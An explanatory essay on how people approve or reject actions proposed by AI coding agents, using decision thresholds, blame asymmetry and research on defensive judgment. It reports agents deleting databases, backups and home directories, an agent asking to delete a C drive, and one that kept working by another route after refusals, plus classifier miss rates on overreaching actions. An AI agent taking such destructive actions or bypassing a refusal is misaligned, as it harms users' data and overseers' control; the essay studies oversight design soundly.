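# Blame Asymmetry and Defensive Judgment in Human Approval of AI Actions

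## How human approval of AI actions works and the two mistakes it can make

Human approval is a safeguard for AI systems that can take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. The software holds a requested action, called the proposal, until a person, called the reviewer, decides whether to allow it. Employers, customers or courts may later blame the reviewer for a wrong decision, possibly more for one kind of mistake than the other.

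Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, are a well-documented example. Suppose a developer asks one to free up disk space, and it proposes a command that deletes a folder called "old_results". The folder may hold files that the project can regenerate in a minute, or the only copy of a month's measurements. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the command and asks whether to proceed. According to Anthropic's guide to permissions, the developer can answer Yes, Yes with a saved rule that lets similar commands run without approval, or No. A No usually stops the agent's turn unless the developer adds a comment explaining why, in which case the agent keeps working.

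Other software offers more choices. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, also lets the reviewer edit a proposal before it runs, so the developer could point the command at a different folder. A reviewer can also pass the request on to someone else. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and half said they required additional human review for high-risk changes.

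Real requests can be more alarming than the one about the folder. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom described an agent that asked to delete the C drive, normally the main disk of a Windows computer. That practitioner asks agents the reason for a deletion and, if it is justified, prefers to do it by hand. In a follow-up survey, 69.2% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they were less likely to allow file deletion than other actions, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so they may act differently when an agent asks for permission.

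People now answer fewer of these prompts. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in "auto mode", in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the person's place. The person still decides in Manual mode, wherever a rule requires a prompt, and after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in total. Commands that would delete something critical, such as the user's home directory, also trigger a prompt in the terminal. If nobody responds within two minutes, Claude Code denies the command.

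The developer's answer about the folder has three uses. First, it permits or stops the command. Second, it may become an approval label, a reviewer's decision used to train a model. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists coding sessions on consumer plans among the material that can be used to improve its models, if the user agrees. Third, it enters the oversight record, the log of proposals, decisions and reasons that an organisation keeps to show that humans supervised the system. When an administrator turns on logging in Claude Code, the software logs each permission decision. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, each entry includes the tool, the decision (accept or reject) and its source, such as a person at the prompt or an automatic setting. If the developer dismisses the prompt without answering, the software records a rejection.

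Many teams keep no such record. Wu and colleagues found that only 20% of the developers they surveyed logged or audited agent actions, but in a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of practitioners wanted persistent information or audit logs. Where a record and a training set do exist, both use the same click that let the command run, so they inherit any distortion in the decision.

### Wrongful approval and wrongful rejection

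If the developer answers Yes and the folder held the measurements, this is a wrongful approval, because the proposal should have been rejected. If the developer answers No and the folder held only disposable files, this is a wrongful rejection, because the proposal should have been approved. Both terms depend on what the command would actually have done. A careful reviewer who follows a sensible rule will still make some mistakes of each kind.

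Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, describes what looks like a real wrongful approval. In October 2025, the developer Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had run a delete command starting from the root of the file system and removed every user-owned file. Wolak had left permission prompts on. By Docker's account, the permission system failed to detect how far the command would reach before Wolak approved it. Docker has a commercial interest in such stories, but this one is based on a bug report Wolak filed at the time.

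Harm from AI agents' destructive actions comes to light when somebody loses files or service and complains. In April 2026, an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, recorded that a coding agent had deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental management platform, in nine seconds, causing a 30-hour outage (*AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026). In July, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI responded to a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files, in some cases a user's whole home directory. Sottiaux said this happened most often when users had given the agent full access and no sandbox, a protected area that limits what it can reach (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Neither account describes a person approving the command, so these are not examples of wrongful approval.

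A wrongful rejection leaves no such loss to report, because the command never runs and there is no outcome to compare with the decision. Claude Code, for example, records whether an approved command succeeded and how long it took. A rejected call is logged as "reject" and, according to Anthropic's guide, produces no result entry. Statisticians call data like this selective labels, because outcomes are available only for approved cases.

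There are exceptions in both directions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes an agent that runs an ordinary build command containing a script that leaks and corrupts the user's private key. The user approved the command and has no record of the damage. A wrongful rejection can surface when the developer opens the folder a week later and finds only junk. The developer also loses time straight away, but it is easy to blame the agent for the delay and hard to recognise it as one's own error.

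A rejection does not always resolve the reviewer's concern, either. Salerno and colleagues interviewed one person who had refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route stayed within the limits that had prompted the refusals.

### The threshold set by stakes

A reviewer cannot avoid every mistake, so the size of the loss from each kind matters. Let W be the loss from a wrongful rejection and H the loss from a wrongful approval, each compared with the outcome of the correct decision. Both include losses to everyone the action would affect. Let p be the probability that the proposal is harmful.

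Approving then has an expected cost of p × H, because the loss H occurs only if the proposal is harmful. Rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, because the loss W occurs only if it is harmless. Approving is at least as good as rejecting when p × H is no larger than (1 − p) × W, which rearranges to:

p ≤ W / (W + H)

A reviewer's approval threshold is the highest probability of harm at which they still approve. The right-hand side is the threshold that the stakes justify. If wrongly keeping the folder causes a loss of 1 unit and wrongly deleting it causes a loss of 9, that threshold is 1/10, or 10%.

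Rejecting proposals can therefore be the better choice even when most of them are harmless. Suppose 100 proposals each have a 20% chance of being harmful. A reviewer who rejects them all will, on average, reject 80 harmless ones, for a loss of 80 units. A reviewer who approves them all will, on average, let through 20 harmful ones, for a loss of 180 units. Someone who sees only the rejected proposals, and learns that most were harmless, could easily think the first reviewer was obstructive.

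If a backup makes the folder easy to restore, H might fall from 9 to 1, which raises the threshold to 50%. Participants in the study by Salerno and colleagues likewise considered whether an action could be undone, and the practitioner with the C drive story relied on backups and version control to make mistakes recoverable. The threshold depends just as much on how far a rejection sets the work back. If the agent only has to make a quick second attempt, W might be 0.1, and with H at 9 the threshold drops to about 1%. A bare No that stops the work sets it back more than a No with an explanation, so the prompt's design affects how cautious a reviewer should be.

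The formula assumes that a rejection prevents the harm, which is doubtful given the agent that found another route, and that all harms are equally large. It also leaves out the options of editing a proposal or passing it on. It still shows that when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the two should not be equally common.

Engineers build the same kind of bias into automated approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent began deleting branches on the shared server. Auto mode's classifier is designed to block this, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the local copies. The classifier works in two stages, and Anthropic told the first to err towards blocking. That stage blocked 8.5%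 of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones, and it missed 6.6% of a separate set of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. A slower second stage rechecks the actions the first has flagged. With both stages running, wrongful blocks fell to 0.4%, but the share of overreaching actions that got through rose to 17%. The set of 52 is too small for the 17% to be precise, but the trade-off is clear. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also acknowledges that the classifier will allow some risky actions and block some harmless ones.

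Fear of blame cannot explain why the first stage leans towards blocking, unless perhaps it influenced the engineers who chose that lean. Leaning towards one decision is not by itself a bias, in people or in software.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Two reviewers with the same stakes can still decide differently. Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise, separates two reasons for this, sensitivity and response bias. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to human oversight, where a person looks for cues that an AI system is creating a risk and may or may not detect them. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer tells harmful proposals from harmless ones. Response bias is a reviewer's leaning towards approval or rejection, whatever their sensitivity. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses "response bias" similarly, for a person's general tendency to accept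 or reject AI advice regardless of its quality.

Sensitivity depends heavily on what the reviewer can see. The command that deletes "old_results" shows the folder's name but not its contents. A prompt that listed the files, their age and whether a backup existed would help the developer avoid both kinds of mistake. Reading the agent's finished code would not help much because, as Wu and colleagues point out, a command's effects may never appear there. By contrast, if only the developer's response bias changes, making them more reluctant to approve, they will make fewer wrongful approvals but more wrongful rejections.

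The word "bias" is misleading here, because sometimes a reviewer should lean towards one answer. Both *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) and *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) treat the setting that maximises the expected payoff as the best, given the costs and benefits of each outcome. If wrongly rejecting an action costs 1 and wrongly approving one costs 9, a reviewer should lean towards rejection. The lean is a fault only if it is stronger or weaker than the stakes justify.

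Simple performance figures can hide such a fault. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of AI-assisted decisions mostly measure accuracy and how often people agree with the AI, and so miss shifts in how much evidence people demand. Two developers might be equally accurate over a year but cause very different amounts of damage, because one mistakenly approves bad deletions and the other mistakenly refuses good ones.

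Poor sensitivity can also look like excessive caution. A reviewer who can't tell safe deletions from harmful ones has to treat them all alike, and should refuse them all if the stakes are high enough. Some of the practitioners who would never allow a deletion may be in that position, while others may exaggerate the danger or prefer to delete files themselves. High approval rates are just as ambiguous. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of manual prompts, which could be because most of the proposals were harmless or because the reviewers were careless.

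Finding a distortion therefore requires comparing the reviewer's threshold with the one that follows from W and H, not just counting approvals and rejections. W and H leave out what will happen to the reviewer personally if the decision turns out badly, which the reviewer may care about a good deal. Does fear of blame move reviewers away from the threshold that the stakes justify?

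## Blame asymmetry: how unequal blame moves the approval threshold

Fear of blame distorts a reviewer's decisions when there is blame asymmetry, meaning that the blame they expect for the two mistakes is out of proportion to the harm each mistake does. Let w be the reviewer's expected blame for a wrongful rejection and h their expected blame for a wrongful approval. Each is the chance that somebody discovers the mistake multiplied by the resulting penalty, such as a reprimand, a lost bonus or a lawsuit. For example, a penalty of 20 with a 50% chance of discovery gives an expected blame of 10. Blame has the same units as W and H, so one unit of blame matters as much to the reviewer as one unit of loss to the people the action affects.

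Approving now costs the reviewer p × (H + h) on average, and rejecting costs (1 − p) × (W + w). The reviewer therefore approves when:

p ≤ (W + w) / (W + w + H + h)

Take the "old_results" folder again, where wrongly keeping it costs 1 and wrongly deleting it costs 9.

| Blame the reviewer expects | w | h | Approval threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| For wrongful approvals only | 0 | 10 | 5% |
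| For wrongful rejections only | 1 | 0 | 18% |
| Equal for both mistakes | 10 | 10 | 37% |
| In proportion to the harm | 1 | 9 | 10% |

A reviewer blamed equally for both mistakes would approve a deletion with a one-in-three chance of destroying a month's measurements, even though a manager might think equal blame is fair. The new threshold is a weighted average of the one that the stakes justify, 10%, and the one that blame alone would produce, w / (w + h), which is 50% when blame is equal. The more blame there is, the closer the threshold gets to 50%. Blame leaves the threshold unchanged only if it is proportional to the stakes, which here means nine times as much blame for a wrongful approval as for a wrongful rejection.

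A reviewer can therefore fear wrongful approvals far more than wrongful rejections and still approve too often. If h is 10 and w is 2, the threshold is about 14%.

Writing proportional penalties into the rules does not solve the problem if one mistake is easier to discover. Suppose the penalties are 10 for a wrongful rejection and 90 for a wrongful approval, but only 1% of wrongful rejections come to light, compared with half of wrongful approvals. Expected blame is then 0.1 for a wrongful rejection and 45 for a wrongful approval, and the threshold falls to about 0.2%. With AI agents, wrongful rejections are likely to be harder to discover, because a rejected command never runs.

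With these stakes, a threshold that is too high can do much more harm per decision than one that is too low. A reviewer with a 5% threshold rejects a deletion that has a 7% chance of being harmful. The average loss from rejecting it is 0.93, compared with 0.63 from approving it. A reviewer with a 37% threshold approves a deletion that has a 30% chance of being harmful, for an average loss of 2.7 instead of 0.7.

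Blame also has a stronger effect on people who care less about the outcome. Without any blame, a reviewer who counts other people's losses at a tenth of their size still has a threshold of 10%, because W and H shrink together. Adding a blame of 10 for wrongful approvals lowers the threshold to about 1%. *Over Accountability* (2023), an article on law and political economy, describes situations in which effectively holding officials to account makes matters worse. Disproportionate blame can likewise lead a reviewer who would otherwise have chosen well to choose badly.

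### When a proposal acts as a recommendation

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models people, such as judges and doctors, who receive an algorithm's recommendation and then decide for themselves. Applied to AI agents, the model suggests that fear of blame makes reviewers approve too much. Many people expect it to make reviewers reject too much, since the owner of a deleted folder will complain and a refused deletion rarely upsets anyone.

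The model has a principal, who designs the algorithm, and a human decision maker, who chooses between a safe option and a risky one. For a bail judge, jailing the defendant is safe and releasing them is risky. For a reviewer, rejecting is safe and approving is risky. As before, the principal loses W when the decision maker wrongly chooses the safe option and H when they wrongly choose the risky one.

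The decision maker bears the same losses, plus an extra one for a mistake made against the recommendation. Call this extra loss w if they wrongly played safe after the algorithm recommended the risk, and h if they wrongly took the risk after it recommended caution. A mistake that follows the recommendation carries no extra loss, so only one of the two can apply to any decision. This produces two thresholds:

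After a recommendation to go ahead: p ≤ (W + w) / (W + w + H)

After a recommendation of caution: p ≤ W / (W + H + h)

With W at 1, H at 9, w at 1 and h at 10, the thresholds are 18% and 5%, so the same person accepts over three times as much risk when the algorithm recommends the action. The recommendation also gives them information about p, which improves their decisions, but the harm comes from the shift in the threshold.

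McLaughlin and Spiess prove that decision makers follow recommendations more often as the extra losses from wrongly deviating grow, until they deviate only when certain. The principal does worse because decision makers make less use of their own evidence. In some settings, any recommendation leads to worse decisions than no recommendation. The distortion disappears when decision makers are sure of the answer and can be large when the case is hard.

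An agent that asks to delete "old_results" has in effect recommended deleting it, so the first threshold applies and the reviewer approves too often. The second threshold could apply in Claude Code's auto mode, when the classifier has blocked several actions and the software asks the person to decide. If the person treats the block as a recommendation to be cautious, the model predicts that they will reject too often.

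Which prediction is right for ordinary proposals depends on two things. The first is whether following the AI protects the reviewer from blame. The model assumes complete protection, but an employer who assigned the reviewer to catch the AI's mistakes may blame them for missing one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a legal analysis of the human oversight rules in the EU's AI Act, which warns that the overseer could become a "liability sponge", absorbing responsibility for failures they could not realistically prevent. In that case, h applies to wrongful approvals even though the AI proposed the action. Researchers have used jurors to test whether people blame a reviewer less for following an AI.

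The other is whether anyone notices wrongful rejections. McLaughlin and Spiess say that safe choices may go unpunished, because nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done outside or how a rejected applicant would have performed. If so, w is close to zero, and any blame for wrongful approvals makes the reviewer too cautious. With the folder's stakes, blame pushes the reviewer towards approval once w exceeds a ninth of h. Partial cover, which reduces h, could be enough to cause this.

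McLaughlin and Spiess also derive the extra loss from prospect theory, in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so it need not come from an employer. If people compare each outcome with what the recommendation would have given them, and count any shortfall double, w equals W and the threshold for the folder is 18%. Similarly, *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* calculates a doctor's treatment threshold from the regret of failing to give a necessary treatment and the regret of giving a harmful one.

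People may instead compare outcomes with the status quo. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, report that holding people accountable for a decision can strengthen their preference for leaving things alone. An agent's request is both a recommendation and a proposed change, so the reviewer could be inclined either to approve it or to reject it.

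A reviewer may also be penalized for every rejection, even a correct one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding an AI should carry "no career cost under a throughput metric", meaning a target for how much work gets done. If each rejection carries a fixed penalty d, the threshold becomes (W + d) / (W + H). For the folder, d = 1 doubles the threshold to 20%, and d = 9 raises it to 100%, where the reviewer approves a deletion they know to be harmful. McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same result for any fixed penalty for deviating from a recommendation. They consider a fixed penalty less realistic for their judges and doctors, but it suits a workplace that counts rejections.

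### Changing the recommendations

If the blame is hard to change, the designer can change what the reviewer sees. McLaughlin and Spiess propose three ways to do this, each with a drawback.

The first is to give the distorting recommendation less often. If judges are afraid to overrule a recommendation to jail, the algorithm should not recommend jail in some cases where it would choose jail itself. Judges who understand this become slightly more cautious in response. For AI agents, the distorting recommendation is the one to go ahead, so an agent should make fewer doubtful proposals. This does more harm than it does in court, because a judge decides every case whatever the algorithm recommends. If the agent never proposes deleting the folder, the developer may never consider it, leaving the disk full.

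The second is to let the algorithm answer "don't know". In one example, the machine's evidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the best design gives this answer for the middle third if the decision maker has no fear of deviating from a recommendation. The decision maker learns from this answer that the case is borderline and remains free to use their own evidence. A well-designed algorithm of this kind leads to decisions at least as good on average as those of the human or the machine alone. However, the designer gives up a definite recommendation in the cases where people most want one, and the guarantee fails if people read "don't know" as a recommendation of caution. An agent could do something similar by asking, "Is there another copy of these measurements?" instead of requesting permission to delete them.

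The third applies when the algorithm shows a risk score, which people may treat as a recommendation. The designer can hide mid-range scores, which are the least informative about the right decision. Unlike the "don't know" answer, this only removes information, so it makes decisions worse for anyone who was using the scores properly. It helps only if the fear of deviating harms decisions more than the missing information does. It also conflicts with the advice in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that overseers should see the system's confidence and limits when they decide. A developer who discovers that the software hid a risk score before a bad deletion would have good reason to be angry.

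All three remedies require the designer to know which way people lean and roughly how far. McLaughlin and Spiess also assume that the decision maker would otherwise weigh the two mistakes correctly. If fear of wrongful approvals already makes a reviewer too cautious, a push towards the AI's proposal could improve their decisions, and removing it would do harm.

### Delaying or passing the case on

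Reviewers can often avoid choosing between Yes and No by asking for more information or passing the request to someone else. Medicine has a standard way to analyse this third option. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the upper one, and test first if it is in between.

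Suppose a colleague can open the folder and find out for certain what it holds, but the delay counts as a loss of 0.5. Asking the colleague is the best choice when the chance of harm is between about 6% and 50%. If we add proportional blame, with w at 1 and h at 9, and nobody blames the reviewer for asking, then asking is best for the reviewer between about 3% and 75%. The reviewer now asks too often, even though proportional blame doesn't distort the choice between approving and rejecting. To remove that effect, people would have to blame the reviewer for the delay in the same proportion, adding another 0.5.

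DeKay and Asch (1998), in *Is the Defensive Use of Diagnostic Tests Good for Patients, or Bad?*, found the same pattern when they added a doctor's expected liability to the threshold model. The risk of liability alone was often enough to widen the range in which the doctor preferred to test, and the range widened further if testing reduced that risk. Some patients benefit from the extra tests, but every patient whose care changes for this reason has a worse expected outcome, because the doctor has traded some of the patient's expected benefit for protection from liability. This is a mathematical result, so it does not measure how often doctors behave this way.

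Passing the case on can be worse still, because the person who receives it may know no more than the reviewer. Suppose the chance of harm is 10% and the reviewer expects a blame of 10 for either mistake. Their expected loss is 1.9 if they approve and 9.9 if they reject. If a colleague takes over both the decision and the blame, the reviewer's expected loss is 1.4, with 0.5 from the delay and 0.9 from the expected harm, which is the same whether the colleague approves or rejects. Passing the case on therefore gives the reviewer the smallest loss, although it improves nothing and leaves everyone else worse off by 0.5. If the reviewer would still get the blame, they would do better to decide for themselves.

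Mary Steffel and colleagues found similar behaviour in experiments. According to Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’*, participants were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice, such as a hotel, meal or business decision, when it was for someone else. The World Economic Forum's *With great power, comes great responsibility* (2016), which covers the same research, adds that people delegated less if they would still be officially responsible. They were willing to delegate to someone without relevant expertise, but avoided people of lower status because they expected to be blamed anyway. The tendency did not extend to delaying the decision or flipping a coin, neither of which gives the responsibility to another person. Choosing a hotel for a colleague is very different from approving a command on a production server, but participants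 were sensitive to who would be responsible, as the calculation predicts.

Delay can still be attractive if nobody counts the harm it does. *Deadly Overcaution*, an essay from the free-market advocacy group CEI, argues that if a newly approved drug will start saving lives tomorrow, people must have died while the US drug regulator was deciding. The essay leaves out the people whom slow reviews protect from bad drugs, but the asymmetry is real, because officials can name the victims of a drug they approved but usually not the people who died waiting for one. With coding agents, delay may become a rejection, as it does when Claude Code's two-minute limit runs out.

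### Does blame work like a cost?

The formula assumes that people weigh blame against other consequences. *Default and Punishment* (Banerjee, Cole and Duflo, 2009) tested something close to this in Indian banks, most of them government-owned. When a loan went bad, a federal commission could investigate the loan officer for corruption. Officers had no comparable reason to fear refusing a good loan, because the banks had no way to penalise excessive caution. The commission's penalties were also not proportional to harm. The most common penalty was a pay cut, even for senior officials, whose frauds were probably very large.

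The researchers followed lending at about 43,000 branches from 1991 to 2006. When a fraud came to light at a branch, the chance of another detection there in the following year rose from 0.08% to over 2%. Lending normally grew by 3.5% a quarter, but in the quarter after the discovery it stopped growing. Two years later, the affected branches had lent nearly 20% less than if they had kept pace with the others. They also moved their lending towards safer industries.

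An investigation might reduce lending without causing fear, by removing corrupt officers or stopping bad loans. But Banerjee and colleagues point out that the fraudulent loans were small compared with the fall in credit, and that other branches of the same bank in the same town also cut lending briefly. They are less sure that the cut was harmful, although earlier research had found that Indian firms were short of credit. The study is good evidence that fear of punishment makes people approve less, but weaker evidence that they approve too little.

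It also suggests that people's beliefs about blame matter more than the official odds. Only 1.2% of branches reported a suspected fraud over the whole period, but bankers described the risk of a corruption charge as a sword hanging over them. In 1999 the commission issued new guidance intended to reassure them, but lending still fell by about 8% after an investigation, as it had before the guidance. An employer's promise to treat reviewers fairly may have just as little effect.

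Fear can even lead to more approvals. The researchers' model predicts that an officer under scrutiny may lend more to a failing firm so that its first loan does not default while investigators are watching. Late repayments fell the year after a fraud was discovered and then rose, as predicted, though the fall was not statistically significant. A reviewer who has approved a bad command could likewise be tempted to approve a risky repair before anyone notices. The threshold formula does not account for this because it treats each proposal separately.

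Penalizing rejection moves people toward approval instead. Agarwal and Ben-David (2013), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied a large bank that switched some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on the volume they lent. The officers made 31% more loans, and the likelihood of default rose by 28%. Although they were responding to a reward, refusing a loan meant forgoing that reward, much like the fixed cost d that a throughput target puts on a rejection.

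Being answerable to others can also change how people think. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, describe three ways of coping with it: conforming to the audience's views, thinking in more complex ways, and bolstering a position already taken. They predict that people will conform when they know what the audience wants and have not yet committed to a position. A developer who knows that the team leader distrusts agents might therefore refuse the deletion without weighing any penalty. If the leader's views are unknown, the same developer might open the folder and look, which would improve their sensitivity and reduce both kinds of mistake. If approval rates change after an employer starts assigning blame, we cannot tell from that change alone which of these has happened.

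## Defensive judgment: choosing the option that is easiest to defend

Defensive judgment means choosing the option that best protects the decision maker instead of the one they believe is best for those they serve. This definition is adapted from management research. In *C. Y. A* (short for "cover your ass"), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) call a decision defensive when a manager protects themselves by deliberately choosing a second-best option over the one they rank as best for the organisation.

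All three parts matter. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 7% chance that deleting "old_results" would destroy something important, and approving is the better choice whenever the risk is below 10%. The developer decides defensively if they know approving is better but refuse because a lost folder would mean an unpleasant meeting with the boss. Refusing is not defensive if the developer sincerely puts the risk at 30% instead, even if that estimate is much too high. If they refuse because they can't be bothered to look in the folder, they have decided badly, but for a different reason.

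The definition depends on what the person believed, which nobody else can see. Beliefs can also change under pressure. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, distinguish accountability that changes what people say they think from accountability that changes how they think. A developer who expects blame may come to believe that deletions are dangerous. Their refusals would then no longer count as defensive but would do just as much harm.

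Defensive judgment also differs from risk aversion, because the option that protects the decision maker can be the riskier one for everybody else. Artinger and colleagues give an example from before the 2008 financial crisis, when a manager who thought an investment was overvalued might buy it anyway because everyone else was buying. *Defensive decision making* (Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues, 2021) reports that some analysts knew they were holding toxic assets but kept them because they feared blame if they sold and the bubble did not burst. Similarly, approving is the defensive choice when everyone else on a team accepts what the coding agent proposes, because the one person who refuses has to explain the delay.

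### How often managers say they decide defensively

Artinger and colleagues asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year "had a defensive component". The average was 2.5, with 80% of managers reporting at least one such decision and 17% reporting at least five.

The managers' examples suggest that the threat need not be a formal penalty. About 35% of the examples involved avoiding conflict and 19% giving in to pressure from superiors, while few managers considered legal consequences important. One manager expected that keeping a senior colleague on the team would do serious damage, but did so anyway to avoid a row over moving them. Parts of the team's service then stalled for 16 months. A reviewer may likewise decide defensively just to avoid an awkward conversation.

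The survey is weaker evidence of how common such decisions are. Its test, whether a decision "had a defensive component", is looser than the definition, and some of the examples don't meet the definition at all. One manager kept a bad IT supplier to avoid the effort of replacing it, which protected nobody. The count could be too high for this reason, but the researchers think it is more likely to be too low, because people tend to under-report such behaviour even when they are anonymous. The sample may also be skewed. Senior managers forwarded the invitation to their subordinates, who forwarded it to theirs, and those who feared the answers may not have passed it on. The researchers estimate that only 1,500 to 2,700 of about 20,000 managers received it. The questions were also about important decisions, so a quarter is not a sensible guess for the many small requests that a coding agent makes.

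Managers reported fewer defensive decisions if their team responded to failure by looking for causes rather than someone to blame. The correlation was moderate (−0.31), but each manager answered both questions, so those who regretted a decision may have described their team as harsher than it was. Politics featured in 14% of the causes that managers suggested for defensive decisions, yet those whose work politicians directly influenced reported no more of these decisions than the rest. The researchers suspect that some managers were using politics as a scapegoat, and some may have blamed their teams in the same way.

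*Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) tested the cause more directly, in an experiment that gave workplace scenarios to 315 managers in a large organisation. It examined psychological safety, the shared belief that people can take personal risks such as admitting a mistake, and authentic leadership, having a boss who is honest and consistent. According to *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (Tran, Nandula and colleagues, 2025), a student summary of the study, neither made a significant difference alone. When both were missing, about 18% of managers made the most defensive choices. An authentic leader reduced this to 12% where safety was low, but made no further difference where people already felt safe.

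The evidence that the working environment affects defensive decisions is better here than in the survey, although the effect was modest and the choices were hypothetical. The managers also estimated that 20% of their own important decisions in the past year were defensive, compared with 34% of their colleagues', so they either under-reported their own or overestimated their colleagues'. The researchers put the cost of defensive decisions at 10.8% of the organisation's annual revenue, but that figure is based on estimates like these.

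### The drug-approval experiment

The 1994 experiment by Tetlock and Boettger is closer to the approval of AI actions, because participants judged whether a drug that could help many people and harm some was acceptable for the US market. The drugs differed in their expected risks and benefits and in whether they were already on sale. Some participants felt accountable for their judgment and others did not.

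Participants were more willing to accept a drug if its risks were lower and its benefits greater. They tolerated risk least when they felt accountable and the drug was not already on sale. If a new drug carried a moderate or high risk, accountable participants were also especially likely to put off the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would have saved many more people than it killed.

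A general dislike of risk would not explain this, because it would apply just as much to a drug already on sale. Tetlock and Boettger argue that loss aversion and the prospect of blame reinforce each other. People weigh losses more heavily than gains, and a new drug imposes losses on people who would otherwise have been unharmed. Those people can be identified, so they or their families can blame whoever approved the drug. A team might likewise refuse an agent's request to delete old files while keeping a nightly clean-up script that is just as likely to delete the wrong ones.

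Accountable participants who faced a risky new drug also thought about the problem in more complex ways, weighing several considerations against each other, so their delays were not a sign of laziness. An employer who checked only whether reviewers were thinking hard would have judged them favorably.

Tetlock and Boettger were unsure whether to call this a bias, because a choice that looks irrational in one ethical or political framework can look reasonable in another. Someone who believes that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one could consistently reject a drug that saves more people than it kills. That belief alone would not explain why feeling accountable made a difference, though accountability may have led people to take the principle more seriously. Tetlock seemed less hesitant later, when he and Mellers listed the result among the "perverse effects" of accountability.

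An organisation that uses AI agents can settle part of this argument in advance when it sets the threshold for approving their actions. If it thinks that destroying a customer's file is much worse than failing to create an equally useful one, it can count the destroyed file as a larger loss. Reviewers who follow that threshold are not being defensive unless they also factor in their own fear of a reprimand.

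The experiment still differs from everyday approval in ways that could matter. No real patients depended on the answers, and a developer who answers dozens of approval prompts a day may stop thinking about blame. An agent's proposal is also a recommendation, which could push the reviewer towards approval.

### Omission bias and outcome bias

Two well-known biases suggest that other people often don't judge both mistakes fairly, which makes reviewers' fear of blame a bigger problem.

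Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more severely than the same harm caused by not acting. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) asked 57 students about John, a tennis player whose opponent in a final is allergic to cayenne pepper. John either recommends a salad dressing that contains it or says nothing when the opponent orders the dressing himself. In both versions, John wants the opponent to fall ill, and the opponent does. 65% of the students rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one rated it as more immoral. In a second story, a witness either lies to the police or keeps quiet, and 68% rated keeping quiet as less immoral, while none rated it as more immoral.

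Thirty-four students also said John should owe more in damages for the recommendation than for the silence, and 14 said he should owe the same for both.

People who act to prevent harm do not reliably get extra credit to make up for this. In another experiment, a railway worker can switch a runaway train between a track with two people on it and a track with three. Of 32 participants, 21 ranked switching the train towards the three people as worse than leaving it heading for them. When the train ended up heading for the two people, ten participants judged the worker's choice better if he had switched the train than if he had left it alone, and nine judged it worse. A reviewer whose approval turns out well may likewise get little credit to offset the blame for one that turns out badly.

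Omission bias seems to affect blame more than it affects choices. Spranca and colleagues also asked people to rate a treatment with a 15% risk of brain damage when doing nothing carried a 20% risk. Only 13% of comparisons favoured doing nothing. That is more than the 2% that favoured treatment when the risks were reversed, but most people still preferred the safer option. In *The omission strategy*, DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) argue that researchers should separate people's own choices from their judgments of others, since the two may have different explanations. Reviewers with no omission bias of their own could still refuse too often because they expect their managers to have it.

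The effect on blame has held up well. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) reports a preregistered replication of the tennis and witness experiment with 313 participants. Each participant saw only one version of each story, whereas the original students had seen all the versions side by side. Participants still judged harmful actions as more immoral than harmful omissions, by nearly half a standard deviation in both stories.

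Yes and No each take one key press, so it is less obvious which of a reviewer's answers counts as the action. Spranca and colleagues found that people consider, among other things, whether the harm would have happened if the person had been absent. Claude Code denies a critical deletion if nobody answers, so refusing has the same result as being away from the desk, and approving looks like the action. If the software instead ran the command when nobody answered, refusing would look like the action. People also blame an omission less when the harm has another obvious cause. The agent is an obvious cause of a deletion it proposed, which may reduce the blame for approving it. Nobody in these experiments judged a person who had approved an AI's action, so we can only guess how people would weigh these features in that case.

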